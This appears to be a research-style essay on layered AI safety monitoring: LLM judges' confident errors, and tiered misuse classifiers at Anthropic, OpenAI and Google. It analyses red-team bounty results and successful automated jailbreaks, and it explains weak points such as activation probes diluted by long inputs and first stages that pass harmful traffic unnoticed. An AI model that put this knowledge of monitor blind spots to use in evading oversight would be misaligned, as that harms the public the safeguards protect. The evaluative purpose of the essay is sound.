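Even if infallible people reviewed every RewardBench verdict that GPT-6 gave with less than 90% confidence, they would never see 41% of its errors. A more accurate judge doesn't necessarily make it easier to choose which verdicts people should check. GPT-6 makes far fewer errors than JEV on JudgeBench, but a larger share of them are confident. Some of these percentages are based on small counts, and GPT-6's 25% is only about six errors. Some of the apparent errors may also be mistakes in the benchmarks' labels. When a person re-read part of a third benchmark, the evidence did not support the labels on 24 of the 26 items that both JEV and GPT-6 had supposedly got wrong.

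Older judges did worse. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on JudgeBench by asking each for a verdict and a confidence score. When GPT-4.1 was at least 90% confident, it was right 83% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B was that confident on 43% of the pairs, but was right on only 54% of those.

The right threshold is hard to guess in advance. *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) found that the median model stated a confidence of 90 or more on 91% of test items, so a threshold in the middle of the scale would send almost no items to people. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that several of 15 leading models had worse calibration (the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy) than a random baseline, although two did better than the human tester. Calibration also depends on the task. Li and colleagues asked three judges whether chatbot answers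 contained made-up claims, without giving them any reference text. The judges agreed with the human labels only 54–56% of the time, barely better than chance, but their average confidence was between 91% and 96%, so sending people only the low-confidence verdicts would have been nearly useless.

### Checking one AI with another

A second model is a cheaper check than a person, but it tends to repeat the first model's confident mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, took JEV's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of texts that people had rated. Three language models from different companies repeated JEV's wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated it 95% of the time. Li and colleagues' data show a similar pattern. JEV gave 2,332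 verdicts with 100% confidence, of which about 50 were wrong. On all but two of the 2,332, GPT-6 and JEV were either both right or both wrong.

Reading a model's internal activations may not solve this. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested pairs of open-weight models on fixed claims. Replacing the models' written verdicts with probes of their activations cut the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. The gain came entirely from the probes' greater accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written verdicts.

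The problem is also unlikely to go away as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same, and that errors overlap more between models from the same developer, which would be a reason to use models from different developers. But among the judges Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were about as correlated across companies as within them.

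### The case for routing

Human raters also make mistakes and disagree with each other. In the sets with several raters, 62 of JEV's 72 most confident errors were on items where the raters were split, so many of these errors may be matters of opinion. When Xu and colleagues reversed the human labels that conflicted with their reward model's predictions, the model trained on the conversation data won 55.7% of its comparisons instead of 51.0%. So full human labelling is not a perfect standard, and a routed system could beat it by sparing people the easy cases.

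Routing also seems to direct human labeling to the pairs where it helps most. On the conversation data, the model trained only on GPT-4o's labels won 49.2% of its comparisons. Adding human labels for randomly chosen pairs raised this to 52.5%, while the same number of targeted human labels raised it to 58.1%.

There is a case for reserving part of the human budget for labelling examples chosen at random, because this measures a dataset's errors well even though it is a poor way to correct them. Jung and colleagues' 500 labelled comparisons already provide some of this measurement, since they include cases where the judge was confident and show how often it was wrong. If people read 500 confident labels chosen at random, they should see about ten examples of a fault that affects one label in 50. They would have only a 39% chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that affects one in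 1,000.

Nobody seems to have published such a check for the AI labels behind a widely used model, or measured how confident errors affected a model trained on them. Xu and colleagues come closest. Their plot shows that the labels their method accepts mostly match the human labels, but they had already corrected those human labels with a reward model.

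## Anthropic's constitutional classifiers: a probe that screens every exchange

Anthropic also uses written rules to train the classifiers that detect misuse of its Claude models. The rules cover what Claude may help with, such as college chemistry homework, and what it may not, such as making chemical weapons. Language models write examples of both, which are used to train a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier is mainly meant to stop *jailbreaks* that concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get an answer that the model would normally refuse.

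In the latest system that Cunningham and colleagues describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an activation probe scores every exchange and a larger classifier checks only those the probe escalates. They ran it for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a "shadow" deployment, which scores exchanges without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the full system would have refused 0.05%, so the larger classifier cleared about 99% of what it received.

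### From separate classifiers to a cascade

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original system, which had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for Claude's answer. The output classifier ran while Claude was writing, so it could stop an answer partway through. But it did not see the prompt, and some answers look harmful only when read with the prompt. Anthropic gives the example of an answer about "food flavorings", which the prompt had set up as code for chemical reagents.

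Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the pair with a single *exchange classifier* that reads prompt and answer together. It used 50% more compute than the original system, and red-teamers (people a company invites to attack its system) found serious vulnerabilities in it at about half the rate. To reduce compute, the researchers put a smaller exchange classifier in front of a larger one, in a two-stage cascade. They then replaced the smaller classifier with a probe to produce the production system.

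| System | Compute (original = 100) | Refusals on real traffic | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 (0.010–0.032) |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 (0.001–0.032) |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 (0.003–0.021) |
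| Production system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 (0.0001–0.028) |

The compute figures are consistent with one another. The first stage uses a third as much compute as the second and escalates 10% of traffic, so the cascade uses 1/3 + 1/10, or 0.433, of a second-stage reading per exchange, which explains the first stage's 77% share. If 0.433 of a reading is 27.8 on the table's scale, running the second stage on everything would use about 64. The production system also uses a second stage built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and escalates 5.5% of exchanges, and 5.5% of 64 is 3.5, which matches the table. Most of the reduction came from removing the small classifier, which had used about 21 units. Escalating fewer exchanges saved about three more.

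The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic announced that the production system's refusal rate was 87% lower than the original's, but that is relative to the 0.38% reported in the original paper. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the original system on production traffic, its refusal rate was 0.073%. Measured against that rate, the drop is about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

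### What the probe computes

As Claude processes each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers, its activations. The probe joins the lists from all the layers into one long vector, ψ, and calculates a weighted sum:

*z* = *W* · ψ + *b*.

Training sets the weights *W* and the constant *b*. The output, *z*, is a *logit*, a score that converts to a probability. A logit of 0 means a 50% chance that the exchange is harmful, 3 means about 95% and −3 about 5%. Since Claude computes the activations anyway, the weighted sum is almost the only added work. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this work takes 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion.

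Scores for single tokens are noisy, and a harmless word can cause a spike, so during training the researchers average the logits over the latest 16 tokens. They found that much shorter and much longer windows both let more attacks through. In live use, they replace the window with an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens the most weight and requires storing only one number per conversation. They did not try training with that average because the window already worked well.

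The training labels cause another difficulty. Each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a verdict at every token. Two exchanges might open with the same harmless paragraph before one of them turns to something dangerous. If training treated every token as harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other, the probe would learn to give the shared opening a score of 50%. To avoid this, the researchers weight each token's contribution to the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce:

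loss = Σ *w*ₜ × ℓ(*y*, *z̄*ₜ), where *w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ) ÷ Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ).

Here *y* is the label, *z̄*ₜ is the averaged logit at token *t*, and ℓ is the usual penalty for a probability that is far from the label. Suppose an exchange had only three scored positions, with averaged logits of −4, −4 and 2. The last would get 99.5% of the weight. The low scores at the first two positions would therefore add almost nothing to the penalty if the label is "harmful", but the high score at the last would add a large penalty if the label is "harmless". That large penalty is appropriate because one high score is enough to interrupt a real user's answer.

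The labels themselves came from another classifier, one that the researchers had fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. It gave each training exchange a probability of harm, and the probe learned to reproduce it. Any kind of harm that the larger classifier consistently underrated would therefore have reached the probe with a low label. (Using the yes-or-no labels from the synthetic data instead made little difference to the test results, but those labels come from language models too.)

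### How well the probe did against old attacks

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had tried to get dangerous information out of a model. None of these red-teamers had contributed to the training data. The researchers set each classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They then counted the attacks that produced a harmful answer without triggering a flag.

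The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, fewer than the small classifier that had been the cascade's first stage and nearly as few as the Haiku classifier that had been its second. Reading only some of Claude's layers made the probe worse, as did removing the smoothing or the weighted loss. The probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the other classifiers did, but such false alarms matter less in a first stage.

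This is encouraging for the production system. The probe presumably uses a far looser threshold when it escalates 5.5% of traffic than when it refuses 0.1%, so it should catch more of these attacks in production. But the attacks were a fixed set, and the people who wrote them were not trying to get past this probe.

An earlier study had the same limitation. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham and colleagues compared several low-compute ways of screening prompts for requests about biological weapons. They trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts and tested on roughly 4,000 disguised versions of a fixed set of dangerous questions and 2,500 harmful prompts from red-teamers. A probe that used a moving average performed about as well as separate classifiers that used 2% to 9% as much compute as the main model. A probe that averaged over the whole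 prompt did worse than even the smallest classifier, because a short dangerous passage in a long prompt hardly changed the average. Retraining only the main model's last layer worked better than any probe and roughly matched a classifier that used 25% as much compute as the main model.

The 2,500 red-team prompts all came from cases where an output classifier had flagged the answer as harmful. If that classifier missed a harmful answer, the prompt behind it never entered the test, so the study could not count prompts that both the old output classifier and the new probe would have missed. This is a milder form of the verification bias in the keyword-list test, because the classifier that selected the prompts was not one of those being tested.

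### What less correlated errors can and cannot do

The 2025 study also tried each low-compute method as a first stage, with the strongest classifier as the second. Using a probe as the first stage reduced computation more than tenfold with no significant loss of accuracy. At some settings, the two-stage system did slightly better than the strong classifier alone, which the researchers attribute to the two making different errors. With a low enough threshold, the probe screened out many harmless prompts that the strong classifier would have wrongly flagged, and few harmful ones that it would have caught.

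So the benefit was fewer false positives. This lets an operator make the second stage stricter and catch more attacks without annoying more users, but it doesn't help catch harmful prompts that the probe has cleared.

More direct evidence is the finding in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the probe's scores tracked the Haiku classifier's less closely than the small text classifier's did. The researchers compared rankings of the red-team exchanges, and all three classifiers had learned from the same kind of data. Averaging the probe's and the Haiku classifier's logits also let fewer attacks through than either alone, while combining the two text classifiers helped only modestly. (The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the test set itself, which flatters the results a little, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and Haiku.)

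These correlations are between scores across a whole set of attacks, so they don't show how many of the probe's lowest-scoring attacks the Haiku classifier would have caught, which is the figure that matters for a first stage. The production system also can't make full use of the difference between the two classifiers, because the Haiku classifier runs only on exchanges that the probe has scored as at least slightly suspicious.

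### How the production system reaches a decision

When the probe's score is below the escalation threshold, the probe alone decides, and the exchange continues. When the score is above it, the Haiku classifier reads the exchange and the system combines the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.

The probe's score therefore makes up slightly more than half of the final score, even after the probe has escalated an exchange. Suppose that the escalation threshold is −4 and the system refuses when the final score is above zero. (These cutoffs are invented, since Anthropic doesn't publish the real ones.) If an exchange gets −3 from the probe and +3 from the classifier, the final score is −0.3 and the system allows the answer, although the classifier puts the probability of harm at about 95%. If the two scores were swapped, the final score would be +0.3 and the system would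 refuse, although the classifier would put the probability of harm at only about 5%.

Averaging the probe's score with the classifier's lets the probe make up for some of the classifier's mistakes, and the test results suggest that this helps overall. But a low probe score can also cause a miss, either by keeping the exchange from reaching the classifier or by outweighing the classifier's score in the average. Upgrading the Haiku classifier would reduce the second kind of miss but not the first.

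### Where the thresholds came from

The researchers set the cascade's first threshold to flag the "vast majority" of attacks from internal red-teaming, which meant escalating about 10% of real traffic. "Vast majority" could mean 95% or 99.5%, and a filter that flags 95% of attacks misses ten times as many as one that flags 99.5%.

Even an exact figure would apply only to attacks Anthropic had already collected. A new type of attack might score lower than all of them. Ordinary misuse may differ too, since a person with a real project and some knowledge of the subject might ask plainer questions than a red-teamer trying to win a bounty.

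Cunningham and colleagues report how much traffic the probe escalated in the production system, but not what share of attacks it caught at that threshold. On their test attacks, they found that a cascade could outperform the Haiku classifier alone with a hundredth of the compute. The second stage uses nearly all of a cascade's compute, so this implies that only about 1% of exchanges were escalated. The production threshold appears to be more cautious, escalating a larger share, which is sensible because results on the test attacks are limited evidence of how well the system would catch new ones.

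The probe did not escalate 94.5% of exchanges, and neither the main text nor the appendices report how many of those were harmful. Estimating that number would require auditing a sample of them.

### What the red-teaming can rank

Anthropic relies instead on paying people to break the system. For each of the four systems, red-teamers tried to find one prompting strategy that worked on eight harmful questions. A strategy counted as a *high-risk vulnerability* if it got answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The maximum bounty was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign.

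The rates in the table fall from 0.019 vulnerabilities per thousand queries for the original system to 0.005 for the production system, which Cunningham and colleagues call the most robust they have evaluated. But the counts behind these rates are very small. The table gives exact Poisson intervals, which show the range of true rates compatible with each count if every query had the same small, independent chance of success. The production system's interval, about 0.0001 to 0.028, contains the cascade's entire interval, about 0.003 to 0.021. One more discovered vulnerability would have raised the production system's rate to 0.010 and put it third out of four.

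Even the comparison with the original system is uncertain. If the two were equally robust, the production system would have had at most one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. There is somewhat better evidence that reading whole exchanges helped. Together, the three systems that do so had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the original. A gap at least that large in their favour would arise by chance about 4.5% of the time.

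All these calculations, including the intervals in the table, understate the uncertainty because the queries were not independent. The production system received 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, or almost two a minute. Many must have been small variations on the same idea, so red-teamers tried far fewer than 198,000 separate ideas. Red-teamers also vary in skill, and one gifted attacker could account for several discoveries. Nobody can tell how much wider the intervals should be without knowing how the queries divide among people and strategies.

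The rules also changed between campaigns. For the cascade and the production system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers sample questions with the marking criteria, and stopped deducting their queries from a limited credit. Better guidance should make each query more productive, but removing the credit limit probably encourages people to send more queries that lead nowhere. The researchers also counted queries only from users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people who had joined for other purposes. This is reasonable, but it makes the denominator depend partly on how often each system refuses.

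Time to discovery doesn't settle the ranking either. Of the four systems, the production system had the longest minimum time to find a vulnerability, at 30 hours. But that was its only vulnerability, so its average was also 30 hours, less than the cascade's average of 33 hours across five vulnerabilities.

Nobody in the bounty programme found a *universal* jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, meaning one that gets detailed answers to all eight questions. According to a footnote in the paper, however, expert red-teamers working outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty figures therefore measure how hard a system is for participants to break with the methods they used. The figures also cover the system as a whole, so they don't separate attacks that succeeded because the first stage passed them from those that succeeded because the second stage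 cleared them.

### Results since January 2026

Stronger attackers have since done much better. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reported a successful automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers in February 2026. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that the attack got between 92% and 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's deployed exchange classifier. According to UK AISI, the attack took months to develop, and Anthropic has since added specific countermeasures. The results from Zhu and colleagues don't separate the probe's verdicts from the second stage's, so they don't show which stage would have to improve.

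When Anthropic announced the new classifiers in January, it noted that jailbreaks often make a model less capable. Some had lowered a model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 74% to 32%. Zhu and colleagues tried 28 jailbreaks on five scientific benchmarks and found that more capable models lost less. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost only 7.7%. The loss was larger on questions that need more reasoning, and it averaged 40% in a preliminary test on a longer agentic task. Still, the researchers advise developers not to count on this loss when arguing that a model is safe to release.

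In an October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic compared its automated red-teaming system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. The automated system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of production classifiers. It needed one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. A low discovery rate in a human bounty, such as the one in 198,000 queries, is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than it appeared in January.

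The 2025 study warned that a probe might hold up worse than a separate classifier under direct attack, partly because it is built into the model under attack. Anthropic argued the opposite in its January announcement, saying that attackers can manipulate a model's final output much more easily than its internal representations. The production system's red-teaming results give the second view some support, but a direct test would attack the probe alone and report how often it failed to escalate. Anthropic has not published such a test.

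Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update to the classifier that guards biology questions on Claude Fable 5. At launch, this classifier flagged almost every biology question and sent it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic rewrote the rules, generated new training data and retrained the classifier, and the number of diverted biology questions fell by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic also checked that the new version "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research questions. The announcement gives no percentage for harmful questions that the old classifier would have caught and the new one misses.

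### Exchanges that no classifier read

The probe screens exchanges only where Anthropic has switched it on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure in one of the company's 2026 risk reports. From May 2025 to April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms that Anthropic uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of this was presumably ordinary work, but without the classifiers there were no flags for estimating how much was not.

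In a 2025 account of its safeguards, Anthropic explains that it deliberately exempts some users from these restrictions after manually checking their organisation and its security. Cunningham and colleagues found accidental gaps too. While developing the new classifiers, they discovered that bugs in the surrounding software could work as well as a jailbreak, and they recommend testing the whole system end to end. A bounty programme will find such a bug only if it affects the connection that the red-teamers use, which Anthropic has set up specifically to run the classifiers.

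## OpenAI's topic classifier and Google's activation probes

Anthropic trained its probe to estimate whether an exchange is harmful. OpenAI's first stage has an easier task. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes a monitor in which a small, fast classifier decides only whether content is about biology. If it is, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, judges how dangerous the content is. Google's first stage for its Gemini models is closer to Anthropic's, since it is also an activation probe trained to recognise misuse.

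### Judging the subject before the harm

OpenAI's reasoning model sorts biology content into threat categories. "Biological weaponization" covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use. "High risk dual use" covers practical help with designing, modifying or spreading a self-replicating agent, which could serve vaccine research as well as an attack. General scientific explanations count as "low risk dual use". Telling these categories apart takes knowledge and judgment, but a much smaller program can recognize that the content is about biology.

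This makes a topic test good at catching dangerous requests that look innocent. For example, OpenAI restricts help with troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment. A polite, competent question about such an experiment contains no sign of malice and may differ from a permitted question only in its details. A small classifier trained to recognise harm could easily give it a low score, whereas a topic classifier only has to detect that it concerns a virus. A topic classifier can also catch types of misuse that nobody anticipated when building it, as long as they are recognisably biology. If OpenAI changes its rules about what users may see, it can update the reasoning model without changing the topic classifier.

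A topic test is weaker when the harm doesn't look like biology. OpenAI's weaponization category includes requests for help in getting around the checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Such a request might read like a question about software or purchasing. A harm classifier could flag the attempt to evade a safety check without recognising the subject at all. Requests in code, such as the "food flavorings" that stood for chemical reagents in Anthropic's example, are difficult for both kinds of filter, but a topic classifier has less to go on. The monitor also covers only the subjects on its list, which are now biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A question about radioactive material belongs to none of them, so this monitor would not send it to the reasoning model, whatever the user intended. (OpenAI may well have other checks for that.)

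With a topic test, the second stage also has to check all the harmless biology, including students' homework. Cybersecurity probably overlaps even more with ordinary work, because so much programming involves passwords, permissions and bugs.

In return, the operator gets a filter that is much easier to test on real traffic. Suppose that 3% of exchanges concern biology and, as in the earlier example, one in 10,000 is harmful. A random sample of 10,000 exchanges would include about 300 on biology, enough to estimate the topic classifier's recall to within two or three percentage points if the true figure is around 96%. It would include only about one harmful exchange, which is not enough to estimate a harm classifier's recall.

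### Separate scores for each tier

OpenAI first used this monitor for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks. A few weeks later, OpenAI used the same monitoring models for GPT-5, so it reported the earlier test results again instead of running new tests.

| Tier | What the test asked | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Is this conversation about biology? | 96.0% | 73.7% |
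| Reasoning monitor | Is this biology content dangerous? | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The 96% is the share of all biology conversations that the classifier recognised, and nearly all biology conversations are harmless. Multiplying the two recall figures gives about 80%, but this doesn't measure how much dangerous biology the system catches. Out of 30,000 biology conversations, the classifier would miss 1,200. If 100 of the 30,000 are dangerous, the 1,200 could include all of them or none. Recall may be above 96% on detailed laboratory questions, which are full of technical terms and should be easy to recognise, but far below that on disguised requests.

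The 83.8% comes from a different and much harder test, which OpenAI built from borderline cases and from successful jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. Recall on ordinary dangerous requests is presumably higher. But if the earlier monitor received those jailbreaks in normal use, the topic classifier had already escalated all of them, so they don't test how the system handles requests that the topic classifier fails to recognise. Neither test measured the topic classifier's recall on dangerous content, which limits how much the whole system can catch.

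### Testing the tiers together

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes how the company extended the design to cybersecurity. A topic classifier looked for cybersecurity content, and a "safety reasoner" placed it in one of three categories, from low-risk dual use to harmful actions such as stealing credentials. OpenAI blocked high-risk messages for customers whose data it had agreed not to keep, unless they had joined its programme for trusted security researchers. For other customers, it relied on monitoring accounts and acting against malicious users afterwards.

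GPT-5.6, which followed in the summer, added activation probes to the first tier for its two larger versions, Sol and Terra. The older text classifiers stayed, and the system escalates content if any classifier flags it, which raises the ceiling on recall. OpenAI also changed how it reported the results. Instead of a separate score for each tier, it published the recall of the whole hierarchy:

| Subject | Prompts | Responses | Overall |
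|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same two tiers and escalation rule, and reports end-to-end testing of the hierarchy. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two smaller models that OpenAI released later in September, use the safeguards from GPT-5.6.

An end-to-end figure is better evidence because both tiers handle the same examples in their normal order. If the topic classifier fails to escalate a harmful example, that example counts as a miss, even if the reasoning model would have judged it correctly. The figure also reflects any tendency for the tiers to make the same mistakes, so nobody has to assume their errors are independent. Since the system can't catch examples that its first tier doesn't escalate, the first tier must have escalated at least 94.8% of the biology examples and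 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. But the figure doesn't show which tier missed the rest. A better reasoning model could reduce the 19.4% missed in cybersecurity only to the extent that the topic classifier escalated those examples.

OpenAI doesn't define "overall", but the figures make sense if it means that the system flagged the prompt, the response or both. In cybersecurity, the system missed 25.1% of prompts and 20.2% of responses. If those misses were independent, it would have missed both in only about 5% of conversations. Assuming that this reading of "overall" is right and that all the figures cover the same conversations, it missed both in 19.4%. Checking the prompt as well caught only one in 25 of the cybersecurity conversations whose response the system had missed, compared with about half in biology. So when the system misses a cybersecurity prompt, it usually misses the response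 too.

OpenAI is less worried about missing a single response because it expects that an attacker would need help with many steps, each of which gives the monitor another chance to catch them. If misses were independent, five harmful exchanges in a row would all get through only about once in 3,600 attempts, even at 80.6% recall. But if the monitor misses an exchange because of the user's subject, language or way of writing, it will probably miss the next four for the same reason. A long project still gives a user more opportunities to slip into a recognisable request, so the argument has some force, but the calculation greatly overstates it.

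### Why a built test set says little about production traffic

OpenAI built the GPT-5.6 test from borderline or plausibly high-risk cases in real traffic, examples from its investigations team, and synthetic examples meant to cover behaviour it had not seen in production. Subject experts checked the examples. This is a sensible way to build a difficult test, but the percentage depends on the mixture. With the same monitor, adding more borderline cases would probably lower it, and adding blatant ones would raise it.

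The examples from real traffic also had to be noticed, which may have happened because a classifier flagged them or an investigator was looking into the account. Conversations that escape both are much less likely to enter the test, though they are the ones that would reveal an unknown weakness in the first tier. The synthetic examples help only with weaknesses that somebody has imagined. The published figure could therefore be too low for everyday misuse, because the test is deliberately hard, or too high, because the test leaves out whatever OpenAI doesn't know about.

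SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has its own set of biology requests that it thinks a model should refuse. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of them with its safeguards on, compared with the 94.8% recall on OpenAI's own biology set. SecureBio's test also counts the model's own refusals, which should make it easier to pass. Part of the gap is probably disagreement about policy, since SecureBio may want the model to refuse some requests that OpenAI allows. Astra refused 82.9% of the same requests, but it allowed 95.3% of SecureBio's harmless ones, down from 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Recall needs to be read alongside a false-positive rate, because a monitor that flagged everything would score 100%, but the GPT-5.6 results give only recall.

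Before it released GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated how often the model would break policy in ordinary traffic. It took anonymised conversations broadly representative of recent use, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with its harassment policy, so about one in 2,100 would not. This exercise didn't test the monitor. A similar exercise on conversations that the topic classifiers had passed would estimate the elusion rate, although the automatic labeller would also miss some cases, and weapons requests are presumably much rarer than harassment. OpenAI can't do this afterwards for customers with zero-data-retention agreements, because it screens their responses as the model produces them but doesn't keep them.

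### Google's probes and the problem of long inputs

The cost comparison at the start comes from a paper on Gemini by Kramár and colleagues, who built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google now uses probes based on this work in public versions of Gemini. The main difficulty the researchers report is that inputs range from a single line to an entire codebase, and existing probe designs that worked on short inputs did not work well on long ones.

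Much of this comes from the same dilution that weakened Cunningham and colleagues' averaging probe. A harmful passage of 200 tokens makes up 20% of a 1,000-token input but 0.2% of a 100,000-token input.

An *attention probe* tries to solve this by learning which tokens matter. It gives each token *t* a relevance score *a*ₜ and a harm score *v*ₜ, then takes a weighted average:

*z* = Σ *w*ₜ × *v*ₜ, where *w*ₜ = exp(*a*ₜ) ÷ Σₛ exp(*a*ₛ).

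Suppose the probe learns to give each token in the harmful passage 20 times the weight of an ordinary token. In the 1,000-token input, the passage then gets 83% of the total weight. If its tokens have a harm score of 4 and the others −2, the weighted average is 3, and the probe confidently flags the input. In the 100,000-token input, the same passage gets less than 4% of the weight because there are so many more ordinary tokens. The average falls to about −1.8, and the probe clears the input. If all the training examples are short, a weight of 20 is enough, so nothing in training requires a larger one.

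Kramár and colleagues' *MultiMax* design replaces the weighted average with the highest harm score at any position, so harmless text around a dangerous passage can't dilute the score. But a longer input gives harmless tokens more chances to produce a single high score by accident. Another of their designs therefore averages over a short sliding window and takes the highest average, much as Anthropic smooths its probe's scores over neighbouring tokens.

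MultiMax handled longer inputs, but the probe also needed more varied training data to handle the other changes Google tested, such as multi-turn conversations and prompts containing known jailbreaks. Pairing a probe with a language model given written instructions about what to flag produced the best accuracy for the money.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They trained probes on synthetic conversations and found that the probes worked well on varied real ones. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models acting as monitors, with roughly a millionth of the computation. They also suggest using such probes as a first filter for monitors that use more computation. The probes are meant to flag conversations that might lead to significant harm, whatever the topic and whether or not the user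 is misusing the model. For example, a parent asking about an accidental overdose is in a high-stakes conversation but isn't misusing anything.

These results don't really conflict with Google's. A probe can work well after the change from synthetic to real conversations and still fail when the input becomes a hundred times longer, so good results on one kind of unfamiliar input are weak evidence of how well it will do on another.

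### How misses rise without an alarm

The difficulty with length means that a first stage can get worse even when nobody changes it. In the earlier example, the service handles 1,000,000 exchanges a month, of which 100 are harmful. The first stage escalates 90 of the harmful ones, and the second stage catches 81. Suppose the company now lets users upload long documents, and 20 of the 100 harmful requests arrive in them. The first stage still escalates 90% of the short requests, but only 30% of those in long documents.

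| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges | 100 | 100 |
| Escalated by the first stage | 90 | 78 |
| Caught by the second stage | 81 | 70 |
| Passed by the first stage | 10 | 22 |

The number of harmful exchanges that the second stage never reads has more than doubled, but the only sign of this in the records is a fall in catches from 81 to 70. Even if nothing had changed, a monthly fall at least that large would happen by chance about one time in five. Anyone who noticed it would naturally assume that misuse had declined. The second stage's recall on escalated items is still 90%. Its workload may even fall, which looks like a saving, because the probe gives lower scores to harmless long documents too.

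Many other changes could have the same effect, including a new language, a new file format, a product that passes web pages to the model, or an unannounced shift in users' habits. Replacing the model is an especially sharp change for a probe because it alters the activations the probe reads. OpenAI therefore trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model.

Since the flags won't reveal the problem, an operator has to monitor the inputs. A shift in their typical length or language is easy to see in the passed traffic without deciding what is harmful. The operator can also insert known harmful examples into long harmless documents and run the first stage on them again. This test would have exposed the drop from 90% to 30% before the upload feature went live. It works only for changes that somebody thinks to test, but length and language are obvious candidates.

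### Deferring only the uncertain cases

Kramár and colleagues' two-threshold cascade sends an input to the language model only when the probe's score falls between the two thresholds. This uses the language model efficiently if the probe's scores are reliable, because a second opinion is most likely to change the outcome in these uncertain cases.

Let *h* be the share of harmful items that score above the upper threshold, *m* the share in the middle band and *l* the share below the lower threshold. If the language model catches a share *r*₂ of the harmful items it reads, then

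system recall = *h* + *m* × *r*₂.

Suppose that 40 of the 100 harmful exchanges score high, 50 fall in the middle and 10 score low. If *r*₂ is 90%, the system catches all 40 high-scoring exchanges and 45 of the middle 50, for a total of 85. If the language model also reviewed the high-scoring exchanges and caught the same 90%, it would wrongly clear four of them, and the total would fall to 81. The band therefore improves recall and gives the language model less to read, but the operator now blocks high-scoring harmless exchanges without a second check. Recall still can't exceed 1 − *l*, or 90%, because the language model never reads the ten low-scoring exchanges, just as with a single threshold.

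Better calibration wouldn't fix this. In the original example, the first stage passed 945,000 exchanges, of which ten were harmful. A perfectly calibrated probe would give those exchanges an average probability of harm of about 0.001%. Each low score would be justified, but the system would still miss a tenth of all harmful traffic.

Also, the "uncertain middle" should lie around 50% only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. Suppose an operator thinks one missed weapons request is as bad as 999 wrongly blocked exchanges. Blocking is then worthwhile whenever the probability of harm is above 0.1%, so the hard decisions are near 0.1%. A band from 20% to 80% would leave all of those decisions to the probe. Moving the band down takes more compute, because many harmless exchanges have low scores and would also go to the stronger model, but for severe harms a second opinion is most useful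 at those low scores.

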